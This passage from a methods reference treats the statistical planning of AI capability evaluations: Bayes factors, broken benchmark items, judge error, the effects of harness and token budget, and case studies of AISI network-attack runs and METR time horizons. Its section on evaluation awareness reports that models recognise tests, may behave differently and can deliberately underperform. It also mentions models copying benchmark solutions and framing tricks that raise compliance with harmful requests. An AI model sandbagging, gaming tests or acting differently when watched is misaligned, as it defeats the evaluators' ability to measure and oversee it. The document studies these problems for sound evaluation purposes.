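The difference is trivial when 15% of AppWorld has been run, but tenfold at 90% of SWE-bench Verified, where most of the apparent precision comes from having run nearly every task. A developer who claims only that a system fails these particular 496 tasks can use the replay's figure. Safety cases usually need a wider claim, and even the complete benchmark may be too small to support it.

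Planners could apply the same technique to their own records by repeatedly drawing 42 runs from an earlier system's results, in the planned pattern of items and repeats, and computing the Bayes factor each time. If strong evidence appears much more or less often than the plan predicts for that system's success rate, the likelihood is probably wrong. The order of the tasks must stay random, however. When Huang ran tau-bench's cheapest tasks first, the first quarter of the tasks accounted for only 11.5% of the cost, but it always missed a required group and led to several wrong verdicts.

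### Success probabilities item by item

Two systems with the same *p*, say 0.1, can differ in a way that matters for safety. If a system passes every item 10% of the time, someone who tries each item ten times will succeed at least once on 65% of them. If it always passes one item in ten and never passes the rest, ten tries still succeed on only 10%. A Bayes factor for 0.1 over 0.3 does not distinguish between these systems.

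*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates a success probability for each item. Each estimate starts with a Beta prior, which every run updates. These estimates give the distribution of any summary, such as the number of items with a success probability above 0.9. A small GPT-5.4 model passed 17 of 27 GAIA questions in one run. After repeated runs, the most probable number of questions with a success probability above 0.9 was only 6.

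These figures are consistent, since a question that the system answers correctly 60% of the time will usually pass a single run. One run therefore can't separate reliable success from occasional success. The average pass rate differed less, at 63% in the single run and about 54% over repeated runs. Luck and the settings could each explain some of that gap, since the single run always took the model's most probable next word while the repeated runs sampled at random. A single run can also make a system look less reliable than it is. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the system failed four of fifteen tasks in a single run but completed two of those four in at least ten of fifteen attempts.

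Repeated runs are expensive, so after every result Kher and colleagues calculate how uncertain they are about whether each item lies above the threshold, then run the item for which another result should reduce that uncertainty most. On the two agent benchmarks, GAIA and ALFWorld, their simplest version needed 43–44% fewer runs than taking the items in turn. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, it saved no runs when the threshold was a 95% refusal rate, because the model treated nearly every request alike, but it saved 54–84% at thresholds of 80% or lower.

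The simple binomial plan doesn't work with adaptive sampling. Items whose status is uncertain are run more often, so the total number of passes no longer estimates *p*, and the Bayes factor has to be computed from a model of the separate items. The savings apply to claims about a fixed list of questions. For a claim about new tasks, extra runs on the same 27 questions don't increase the number of questions sampled.

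A small question set can be more informative if earlier models have already shown how hard each item is. In *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025) ran six GPT models ten times on each of 50 questions. They used the results to calculate where a new model would rank among these six "anchor" models, which divide the scale into seven intervals. The most likely interval still had a probability of at least 65% with 20 questions, but below 50% with ten or fewer. Each interval had a prior probability of roughly one in seven, so 65% corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 11 for that interval over all the others combined, and 50% to about 6.

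These figures are probably too optimistic. Xiao and colleagues tested only five new models, whose true ranks nobody knew, on questions chosen to separate models. They also treat ten runs of one question as ten independent observations. Suppose two neighbouring anchor models each have a success probability of 0.01 on a question, the lowest value the method allows, and a new model passes it ten times out of ten. The method gives that result a probability of 10⁻²⁰ if the new model lies between the two anchors. The model may have seen that question before, but no evidence from the other 49 questions could make a position between those anchors plausible again.

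### Broken items

The scorer can also be wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended that evaluators move to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that advice in July, after an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Investigators working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the 731), and experienced engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%, which could be too low because the 445 tasks that passed the filter were not reviewed further.

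Some of these faults make correct solutions fail, such as tests that require details missing from the instructions. Others let wrong solutions pass because the tests check too little. If every broken task rejected all correct solutions, a system that wrote only correct solutions could not have scored much above 70%. The best score had reached 80.3%, so it must be possible to pass some broken tasks, honestly or not. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

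A planner can put both kinds of error into the likelihood. Let *u* be the chance that the scorer fails a correct attempt, and *v* the chance that it passes an incorrect one. The probability of a recorded pass is

$$p^{*}=(1-u)\,p+v\,(1-p),$$

and *p*\* takes the place of *p* in the binomial formula. Suppose that *u* = 0.3 and *v* = 0. Success probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3 then produce recorded pass rates of 0.07 and 0.21. If the developer ignores the errors and uses the original pass marks for 42 runs, a system with *p* = 0.3 has only a 39% chance of producing strong evidence for H1, instead of 85%. Its chance of producing misleading evidence that it is *less* capable rises from 1.5% to 19%. Strict tests therefore favour a developer who argues inability.

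With the corrected likelihood, a recorded pass still triples the Bayes factor, but a recorded failure multiplies it by 0.85 instead of 0.78, because some recorded failures are scoring errors. Under the same rule as before, the evaluation then needs 61 runs instead of 42.

False passes weaken the evidence most when the capability is rare. In the earlier test of a success rate of zero (H0) against 1% (H1), one correctly scored pass ruled out H0. If the scorer passes 2% of incorrect attempts, the recorded rates become 0.02 under H0 and 0.0298 under H1, and a pass multiplies the Bayes factor by only 1.49. If H0 is true, the number of runs needed for the expected evidence to be strong rises from 230 to about 1,230. When testing for such low success rates, having an expert check every recorded pass is likely to be much cheaper than making a thousand more runs.

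The formula for *p*\* assumes a fresh chance of error on every run, which is fine with one run per item. But a broken test rejects the same correct solution every time, so its errors are perfectly correlated across repeated runs. If a fraction *w* of items can never be passed, the likelihood for one item becomes a mixture:

$$P(k_i)=w\,[k_i=0]+(1-w)\,\mathrm{BetaBin}(k_i\mid T,a,b),$$

where the bracket is 1 if the item has no passes and 0 otherwise. With *w* = 0.3 in the earlier example, an item that fails all four runs multiplies the Bayes factor by 0.75 instead of 0.61. Items with at least one pass count as before.

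If an audit can find broken items, removing them beforehand is better than modelling them. The audit should either finish before anyone sees the new system's results or examine passes and failures equally carefully, because checking only the passes can lower the score but not raise it.

### Errors by model judges

Many evaluations use a language model to score answers. Researchers often check such a judge by measuring how well it agrees with people on a sample of answers, then analyse its scores as if people had given them. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated this practice and found that it produces too many false positives. For ratings on a scale, the problem was often worst when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". For pass-or-fail scores, better agreement reduced false positives but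 did not eliminate them. A judge that is usually right may still, for instance, score long or confident answers too highly, and so favour one system over another.

Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, in which the judge scores every answer and people score a random subset. The subset shows how far off the judge is on average, and the analysis corrects for that error. With a moderately good judge, each human label is worth about 1.5 labels. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels. The method gives a corrected estimate and its standard error, and in a large evaluation a planner could put both into Pawel and Held's formula to get a Bayes factor.

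For a small evaluation, the planner can give *u* and *v* priors based on the human checks and average the likelihood over them:

$$P(k\mid p)=\iint \binom{n}{k}\,(p^{*})^{k}(1-p^{*})^{n-k}\,\pi(u)\,\pi(v)\,du\,dv.$$

All the runs share the same unknown error rates, so adding runs doesn't reduce this uncertainty. Suppose that people checked 30 incorrect answers from an earlier system and found that the judge had passed three. With a flat prior, *v*, the rate at which the judge passes incorrect answers, could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 26%. If the judge also fails 10% of correct answers (*u* = 0.1) and passes 26% of a new system's answers, the system's true success probability could be anywhere from about 26% (if *v* is 4%) to zero (if *v* is 26%). Ten thousand more judged runs would barely narrow that range, but a few dozen human labels on the new system's own answers would narrow it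 considerably.

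## Controlled experiments: whether a model has one success probability

Even with independent runs and a perfect scorer, an evaluation measures a model's success probability with one particular token budget, prompt and set of tools. A safety case usually needs to establish what the model could do with better elicitation, which can be very different. Suppose a system passes 10% of its runs with a budget of one million tokens and 30% with ten million. A developer who tests it 42 times at the smaller budget has an 88% chance of getting strong evidence for *p* = 0.1 over *p* = 0.3. With 420 runs, which use as many tokens as 42 runs at the larger budget, the developer is almost certain to get it. That evidence is correct for the smaller budget, but a developer who took 10% as the limit of what the system can do would be wrong, and the extra runs would make the mistake look better supported.

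A plan can address the second question only if its likelihood links the two success rates. Experiments that hold the model fixed and vary the setup show how much those rates can differ.

### Inference compute

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports the broadest such experiment. It tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks, with five runs per task in each of two conditions. The model learned whether each submitted answer was correct in only one of the conditions. All the models used the same simple harness (the program that passes text and tool results to a model and carries out its actions). They could submit many answers, and the harness summarised earlier work when a run became too long for the model to read at once. The table compares the success rate at the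 budget evaluators usually allow with the rate at a much larger one, averaged over models and both conditions.

| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Budget tested | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
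| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied a lot between models, with standard deviations of 10 to 11 points, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems. The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the usual budgets were already large and the experiment less than doubled them. The Decoder reports that going from one million to ten million tokens raised success on those benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, however, a budget 625 times larger made almost no difference.

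The study also reused AISI's cybersecurity results, which are more relevant to dangerous capabilities. On 71 hacking challenges, all ten models tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. According to The Decoder, about 8% of the cyber tasks were solved only with more than 10 million tokens. AISI also found that no model could complete a simulated network attack, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. With a 10-million-token limit, all of these models would therefore fail on that attack, and the Bayes factor for a capable model over an incapable one would be 1, regardless of the number of runs.

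More compute doesn't always help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found that a much larger token budget gave one model negligible gains on Cybench, another set of security challenges. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that agents' solutions kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but with diminishing returns. A planner can check whether more tokens are likely to help by plotting success against tokens used in a few long pilot runs. If success is still rising at the token limit, the planner should lengthen the runs before adding more of them.

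The success rate also depends on what counts as a pass. McFadyen and colleagues count a run as successful if any of its submissions is correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing more than one submission raised the success rate by 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when it wasn't. The higher figure may be the relevant one for hacking, because someone trying to break into a computer can see whether an attempt worked, whereas a person asking for medical advice usually can't check the answer.

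### Changing the harness

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both results. The standard harness, used for every company's models, lets the model carry forward its own notes. The second harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The two runs also used different settings for how much the model reasons. With the maximum setting in both harnesses, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%.

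These results also show that a planner can't measure each elicitation effect separately and multiply them. With the standard harness and low reasoning effort, the model scored 17.5%. Raising the effort to maximum multiplied that score by 3.6, and changing the harness instead multiplied it by 5.6. Applying both multipliers would give a score of 351%. In the better harness, the reasoning setting hardly affected the score.

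Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a similar experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score because it was testing its own model, but ARC Prize's results for the later model were in the same direction. The table adds comparisons from other benchmarks. Some of these benchmarks give partial credit, so the ratio in the last column only roughly measures how much of the higher success rate the weaker setup revealed.

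| Model and benchmark | Source | Weaker setup | Stronger setup | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Pro | *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* | 45.9% | 55.4% | 0.83 |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | ARC Prize | 62.7% | 98.6% | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC-AGI-3 public games | OpenAI | 13.3% | 38.3% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.7, ClawMark | Zhang and colleagues | 12.0% | 70.4% | 0.17 |
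| GPT-OSS-120B, MedWeb | Wang and colleagues | 0% | 26% | 0 |

The first row comes from *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), which argues that a published score measures the model and harness together. The last row comes from *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026), which ran five open models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. On MedWeb, a group of 24 hospital administration tasks done in a web browser, GPT-OSS-120B failed all 72 of its runs with the Codex harness and completed 26% with Claude Code. Even if the three runs of each task count as one, 24 failures favour *p* = 0.1 over *p* = 0.3 by about 400 to 1. A developer who tested only with Codex would have had strong evidence for a success rate well below what the model achieved with Claude Code.

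Token use would have given a warning in that case, since the failed runs averaged about 100,000 tokens and the Claude Code runs about 4 million. Other failures are harder to notice. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models on ClawMark, a set of office workflows that last several simulated days. With Codex, all 400 of Kimi K2.7's runs ended normally and produced output the scorer could grade, but the average score was 12%. With another harness, OpenCode, only 88% of runs ended that way, but the average score was 70%. Checking only for crashes and missing answers would have suggested that Codex was better.

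The table overstates the typical effect, because researchers are more likely to highlight large gaps. Wang and colleagues' results across all their combinations are more representative. On average, 58% of the variation in scores came from the model, 12% from the harness, 12% from the match between model and harness, and 18% from differences between repeated runs. *BankerToolBench* (2026) compared three harnesses on investment banking tasks and found that the choice had a relatively modest effect. In small experiments, noise can also look like a harness effect. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the agent's strategy moved GPT-4o's success rate by 27 percentage points, but on only 15 tasks, and the paper estimates the noise from a single trial at about 13 points.

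The share due to the match between model and harness matters for planning because a harness that worked for an earlier model may suit the next one badly. Zhang and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4 Flash scored higher than MiniMax M3 on a set of software problems when both used Codex (36% to 31%), but lower when both used OpenCode (32% to 63%).

### Tools and prompts

To find out which parts of a harness matter, Wang and colleagues built one whose features they could switch off individually. They limited the model's context to about 65,000 tokens so that long tasks would exceed it. Without summaries of earlier steps, Qwen3.6-35B's success rate on the browser tasks fell from 44% to about 5%. The way the harness presented its tools also mattered. When the model had to search for each tool and then call it through an intermediary, it often called the tool directly and the harness rejected the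 call. Qwen's success rate on questions about long patient histories fell by 14 points, although the underlying tools were the same.

Prompts affect whether a model attempts a task. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) tested 37 open models and found that presenting a harmful request as hypothetical reduced outright refusals by 5.8 percentage points. In 21 of 140 comparisons on a set of harmful requests, changing the framing had a statistically significant effect, and the largest effect was a 30-point increase in compliance. A refusal counts as a failure in a capability evaluation, so a developer who uses one prompt may be measuring the model's willingness to help as well as its ability.

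None of these comparisons involved fine-tuning, which is further training on the task or on following such requests. Someone with access to a model's weights could raise its success rate further by fine-tuning it, so even the stronger setups in the table don't show the most a model can do.

### Behaviour that depends on being tested

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Recognising a test is called evaluation awareness, and one way to measure it is to count how often a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collects several such figures. Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims). Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. These figures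 are lower bounds, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

The second way is to show a model records of conversations and ask which ones came from tests. Li and colleagues did this with 12 models and 746 records. They scored each model by the chance that it rated a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of ordinary use. Guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones. The wording of the question mattered here too, with a fixed set of questions lowering scores by up to 0.08 compared with questions chosen for each model.

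A model that recognises a test may not behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* found only weak links between models' ability to detect tests, changes in their behaviour and how easily researchers could alter that behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites earlier work in which only five of 25 models complied with requests at noticeably different rates when they believed they were being observed. It also cites evidence that models are more sensitive to safety evaluations than to capability evaluations. But Li and colleagues note that experiments have shown models can deliberately underperform on capability tests. An evaluator therefore can't use a detection rate of 0.89 to calculate a correction to the pass rate, or assume that no correction is needed.

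*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined to assess whether a leading model was aligned because the model so often said that it was being tested. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) suggests using the cause of this awareness to decide whether it matters. If the task itself triggers it, the same task should also trigger it in real use, and the test may still predict the model's behaviour. Awareness caused by the artificial environment won't be reproduced in real use. This reasoning applies to predictions about ordinary use, and gives less reassurance about what the model could do for someone who finds a way to remove the awareness.

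### A two-level model

All of these effects fit a likelihood with one extra parameter. Let κ be the system's capability, its success probability with the best elicitation the claim is meant to cover. Let *s* be the chance that the system shows this capability in the setup the evaluator uses. The success probability that the evaluation measures is then

$$p=\kappa\, s.$$

Wang and colleagues' data show a similar pattern. On two groups of tasks, they compared how often each harness produced an answer with the quality of its answers on questions that every harness had answered. In eight of ten combinations of model and task group, scores on the shared questions differed by only 2 to 6 points between harnesses, while the rate of answering differed by up to 54 points. In those combinations, the harness mainly changed *s*. The analogy is imperfect because questions that every harness answers may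 be unusually easy, and Kimi's results on ClawMark show that a run can produce an answer without showing the capability.

If *s* applies to every run independently, pass counts alone can't separate it from κ. A system with κ = 0.3 that shows its capability in a third of its runs passes 10% of the time, and so does a system with κ = 0.1 that always shows it. The robust designs give each run less weight, so evidence for the wrong hypothesis builds up more slowly, but they still can't distinguish these two systems.

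The setup can also succeed or fail as a whole, as Codex did with GPT-OSS-120B. Then *s* is the chance that the setup works for this system, and with probability 1 − *s* every run fails. The likelihood of *k* passes in *n* runs becomes a mixture like the one for broken items,

$$P(k\mid\kappa)=(1-s)\,[k=0]+s\binom{n}{k}\kappa^{k}(1-\kappa)^{n-k},$$

where the bracket again equals 1 only if there are no passes. Take H0 to be κ = 0.1 and H1 to be κ = 0.3, and suppose that ten runs produce no passes. In the simple model, this result favours H0 by 0.349 to 0.028, or 12 to 1, which is strong evidence. If there is a 20% chance that the setup hides the capability, the Bayes factor is

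$$\mathrm{BF}_{10}(0)=\frac{0.2+0.8\times 0.028}{0.2+0.8\times 0.349}=0.46,$$

which favours H0 by only 2.2 to 1. The table extends the comparison to larger evaluations with no passes.

| Runs, all failed | Odds for κ = 0.1 over κ = 0.3, simple model | Capability shown in 80% of runs | 80% chance that the setup works at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 to 1 | 6.8 to 1 | 2.2 to 1 |
| 20 | 152 to 1 | 46 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
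| 42 | 38,000 to 1 | 3,100 to 1 | 1.05 to 1 |

In the last column, more failures provide less evidence about capability. A system with κ = 0.1 should pass about four of 42 runs, so 42 failures are nearly as surprising under H0 as under H1. The best explanation is that the setup doesn't work. If the hypotheses began at even odds, the probability that the setup doesn't work rises from 20% to 57% after ten failures and 98% after 42.

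A developer who ignores this possibility will overestimate how safe the plan is. With 42 runs and the original pass marks, a system with κ = 0.3 has a 21% chance of producing strong evidence for H0, compared with 1.5% in the simple model. The correct analysis treats zero passes as inconclusive. It reduces the chance of misleading evidence to about 1%, but it also lowers the chance of strong evidence for the true hypothesis from 85–88% to just under 70%.

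A single correctly scored pass proves that the setup can show the capability. The factor *s* then appears in both likelihoods and cancels, leaving the ordinary Bayes factor. An evaluator can therefore include some easy items that need the same tools as the hard ones. If the system fails those too, something is probably wrong with the setup. However, easy items can't reveal a token budget that is too small for the hard ones because, as AISI points out, a fixed budget runs out on the longest tasks first.

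When H0 is that the system can't do the tasks at all (κ = 0), it predicts zero passes whether or not the setup works. The Bayes factor after *n* failures is then

$$\mathrm{BF}_{10}(0)=(1-s)+s\,(1-\kappa_1)^{n},$$

where κ₁ is the capability under H1. It can never fall below 1 − *s*, so with *s* = 0.8 the odds for H0 can't exceed 5 to 1. Strong evidence of inability requires *s* to be above 0.9, however large the evaluation.

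### Estimating the chance that capability is shown

Because *s* affects the Bayes factor itself, its prior is one of the analysis priors, which the reviewer has to accept. A developer who knows nothing about *s* might give it a flat prior from 0 to 1. If *s* applies to each run, the observed success probability is then spread evenly from 0 to 0.1 under H0 and from 0 to 0.3 under H1. H0's density is three times as high where the two ranges overlap, so the evidence for H0 can never exceed 3 to 1, even with unlimited runs. Evidence for H1 has no such limit, because a success probability above 0.1 is impossible under H0. The evaluation can therefore provide strong evidence that the system is dangerous, but not that it isn't.

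Separate elicitation studies can remove this limit if they show that *s* is at least a third. H1 then implies a success probability of at least 0.1, so the two ranges no longer overlap and further runs can again provide strong evidence for H0. Three of the five ratios in the table of setups are above a third, one of them barely.

But those ratios compare a weak setup with the best one that researchers tried. A better setup may exist, so the ratio probably overestimates *s*, which makes an inability argument look stronger than it is. The ratio may also change with the next model. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually reach higher performance at large budgets and that fixed budgets can understate their capabilities more, so an estimate of *s* from an older model may be too high for a newer one. And if a model deliberately underperforms in both setups, the ratio doesn't measure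 what it held back.

For a setup that works or fails as a whole, evidence about whether it works has to come from systems that evaluators already know to have the capability, for example because another team has demonstrated it. Suppose the setup revealed the capability in all *m* such systems. Starting from a flat prior, the expected chance that it fails on the next system is 1/(*m* + 2). The developer can get strong evidence for κ = 0 only if that chance is below 0.1, which takes at least nine systems. With nine successes and κ₁ = 0.2, the evaluation then needs 21 failures in a row. Those runs are easier to get than nine comparable systems, which may be impossible to find for a capability that only the newest models could have.

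Elicitation studies therefore seem able to provide a useful prior on *s* for ordinary causes of failure, such as a short token budget or an unsuitable harness, if they use recent models and include the system under test. A few runs of that system in several setups will often be more informative than many runs in one. Elicitation studies can't provide a useful prior for deliberate underperformance until researchers can directly measure its effect on capability scores.

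### Claiming only what was tested

The alternative is to leave *s* out and define the hypotheses in terms of the setup. The developer then claims that the system passes 10% of these tasks with a stated harness, at most ten million tokens and one submission per run, rather than just that it passes 10% of them. The simple likelihood is then the right one for this purpose, provided the runs are independent and correctly scored. McFadyen and colleagues come close to this view when they recommend treating the token budget, the feedback and the submission rules as part of the definition of what an evaluation measures. They also recommend that evaluators report success over a range of budgets. Low budgets show what people with few resources could do with the model, and high budgets what a well-funded group could do.

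Evaluators still disagree about which setup to use. OpenAI argues for the settings in its own products because they match real use. ARC Prize still treats its standard harness as the fair way to compare companies, but now publishes results from both setups. The two harnesses measure different things, and the stronger one is more relevant for a dangerous capability because an attacker has no reason to choose the weaker.

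A deployment decision depends on the broad claim, which is an obvious objection to making only the narrow one. A developer could also choose a setup in which the system does badly and report the result accurately. Requiring the reviewer to approve the setup in advance would prevent the worst abuses, but someone would still have to argue that nobody outside the laboratory will elicit much better performance.

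That argument is easier to examine when the developer keeps it separate from the Bayes factor. Suppose a system passes four of 42 runs. For the setup tested, this result favours *p* = 0.1 over *p* = 0.3 by about 170 to 1. For a reviewer with a flat prior on *s*, the chance that each run shows the system's capability, the same result favours κ = 0.1 over κ = 0.3 by only 1.3 to 1. If the developer publishes the pass count and the setup, readers can make that conversion with their own view of *s*. They can also see that the disagreement is about elicitation, which another thousand runs in the same setup wouldn't settle.

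## Case reports: the calculation applied to evaluations already run

Nobody appears to have planned a published capability evaluation with a predictive Bayes factor. This section therefore applies the calculation to three AI evaluations that have already been run, to show what testers could have learned from it beforehand. The Bayes factors and the chances of strong evidence for these three are this reference's own calculations, and the evaluators published none of them. The fourth case is a forecast from cosmology whose outcome is now known.

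### Ten runs of a simulated network attack

"The Last Ones", the simulated network attack in the compute study by McFadyen and colleagues, requires a model to take over a company network in 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 runs. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

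Suppose a planner had asked whether ten independent runs could separate a success probability of 0.3 from one of 0.6. Each completed run doubles the Bayes factor for 0.6 over 0.3, and each failed run multiplies it by 4/7. Strong evidence for 0.6 requires at least seven completions, and strong evidence for 0.3 requires at most two. Whichever hypothesis is true, there is a 38% chance of strong evidence for it and a 61% chance of an inconclusive result. All three of AISI's results were inconclusive, since three completions favour 0.3 by 6.3 to 1 and six favour 0.6 by 6.8 to 1. An 80% chance of strong evidence for the true hypothesis would require 27 runs. At AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per run, 27 runs would use up to 2.7 billion tokens, compared with up to 1 billion for ten.

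Ten runs were ample, however, for testing whether the model could finish at all. A model with *p* = 0.3 has a 97% chance of finishing at least once in ten runs, and one genuine completion rules out *p* = 0. An evaluation can therefore show that a capability exists even if it is too small to show how reliable the capability is.

The values 0.3 and 0.6 come from the results, which a planner would not have had in advance. Before the first test, a planner knew that the best earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had finished none of its ten runs. Updating a flat prior on that record yields Beta(1, 11), which gives a 9% chance of three or more completions in the next ten runs. This forecast is reasonable for another ten runs of Opus 4.6 but poor for its successor, because it doesn't account for progress between models.

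Before the second test, the planner also knew that the old checkpoint had completed three of its ten runs. Under H0, the new checkpoint has the same success probability as the old one, and under H1 it has a higher one, with flat priors on the probabilities. Strong evidence of improvement then requires at least eight completions in the ten new runs. A checkpoint with *p* = 0.6 has only a 17% chance of reaching eight. The six completions AISI observed favour improvement by about 2 to 1. AISI had other grounds for calling the newer checkpoint stronger, including its three completions in ten runs of "Cooling Tower", a second network that no model had finished before.

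AISI also records how many of the 32 steps each run completes. The earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview averaged 22 and Opus 4.6 averaged 16. A run that gets stuck at step 10 can't complete the later steps, so ten runs don't provide 320 separate results. If every step is equally hard for a model that has reached it, recording where each run stopped adds only 4–7% to the expected log Bayes factor for a success probability of 0.3 against 0.6. For Mythos Preview's first ten runs, the step counts weaken the evidence for 0.3 from 6.3:1 to about 3:1, because the failed runs got further than 0.3 predicts. Step counts are more useful for comparing models that never finish, because their completion counts are all zero.

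McFadyen and colleagues list the range as a single task, which limits the claim more than the number of runs does. Even 27 runs would establish a success rate only for this network and this token limit. If runs on the same network had a correlation of 0.5, ten runs would provide less evidence than two independent runs about small company networks in general. A planner with money for 27 runs would learn more about attacks on networks in general by spreading them over several networks, but AISI had only two. AISI also found that performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, and it warns that the simulated network has no active defenders.

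### Long tasks in METR's suite

METR summarises a model's capability as its time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model works. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the method. They fit a logistic curve to each model's results, in which the chance of passing a task that takes a person time *t* is

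$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here *h* is the time horizon, since *p* is one half when *t* = *h*, and β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Two models with different horizons therefore have different success probabilities on the same task, and that difference is enough to compute a Bayes factor. Kwa and colleagues found that the tasks a model completes 80% of the time were four to six times shorter than those it completes half the time. This implies that the slope is between about 0.77 and 1, and that a model has a 63–67% chance of success on tasks half as long as its horizon.

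Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. Suppose a planner wants to know whether a new model has a horizon of 16 hours (H0) or 32 hours (H1), and treats all five as 16-hour tasks. The chance of success on each is 50% under H0 and about 65% under H1. If the model passes all five, the Bayes factor is (0.65/0.5)⁵ = 3.7 in favour of H1. If it fails all five, the Bayes factor is 5.9 in favour of H0. No result on these tasks can be strong evidence, so the planner could know before the first run that the tasks can't detect a doubling of the horizon. The planner would need roughly 110 such tasks for an 80% chance of strong evidence. The problem is slightly worse for recent models. Claude Opus 4.6's fitted curve is flatter, with a ratio of about ten between the task lengths at which it succeeds 50% and 80% of the time. This lowers the 65% to 60%, and the Bayes factor for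 passing all five tasks to 2.5.

Including shorter tasks adds a little evidence. The suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If the 26 that take less than 16 hours average about 11 hours each, all 31 have a combined expected log Bayes factor of 1.3, or odds of about 4 to 1. Much shorter tasks add little evidence each, because both hypotheses predict a high success rate on them, and the amount they add depends on the exact shape of the curve.

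METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six runs per task, but runs of the same task are strongly correlated. The paper reports that, on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always passed about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If the model passes the mixed tasks half the time, the correlation between runs of the same task is about 0.67. Suppose a new model passes all six runs of all five long tasks. Treating the 30 runs as independent gives odds of about 2,600 to 1 for the 32-hour horizon. Accounting for the correlation gives 7.7 to 1, which is still inconclusive.

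METR has reached a similar view of the suite's limits by other means. It states on its tracker that values above 16 hours are unreliable. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, which is much more precise but still not precise enough to detect a doubling. AISI also estimates time horizons from a collection of separate cyber tasks, which has the same limit. It contains six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview passed all six every time.

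### When the curve or the scoring is wrong

All of these figures assume that the logistic curve is right. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) tested that assumption by replacing every failure by Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with a success. This made Claude's record strictly better but lowered its estimated horizon from 12 hours to 9. The original curve was flat partly because the logistic model doesn't account well for occasional failures on very easy tasks. A flat curve predicts higher success rates on long tasks, and there are few tasks of that length to correct it.

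The choice of tasks can matter even more. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to just over seven hours. Most of that change came from a handful of optimisation problems on which the model did unusually well. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, and its confidence intervals account for it, but not for errors in the task lengths. METR measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. It found that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so a "16-hour" task could plausibly take from 4 to 64 hours.

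One of METR's findings still supports using the curve for planning. When METR predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit, a version with the same slope for every model did best. A planner can therefore take the slope from earlier models instead of guessing it for a new one, but shouldn't treat the resulting horizon as exact. One of the method's main authors has warned that many people overstate the precision of these measurements (METR, 2026).

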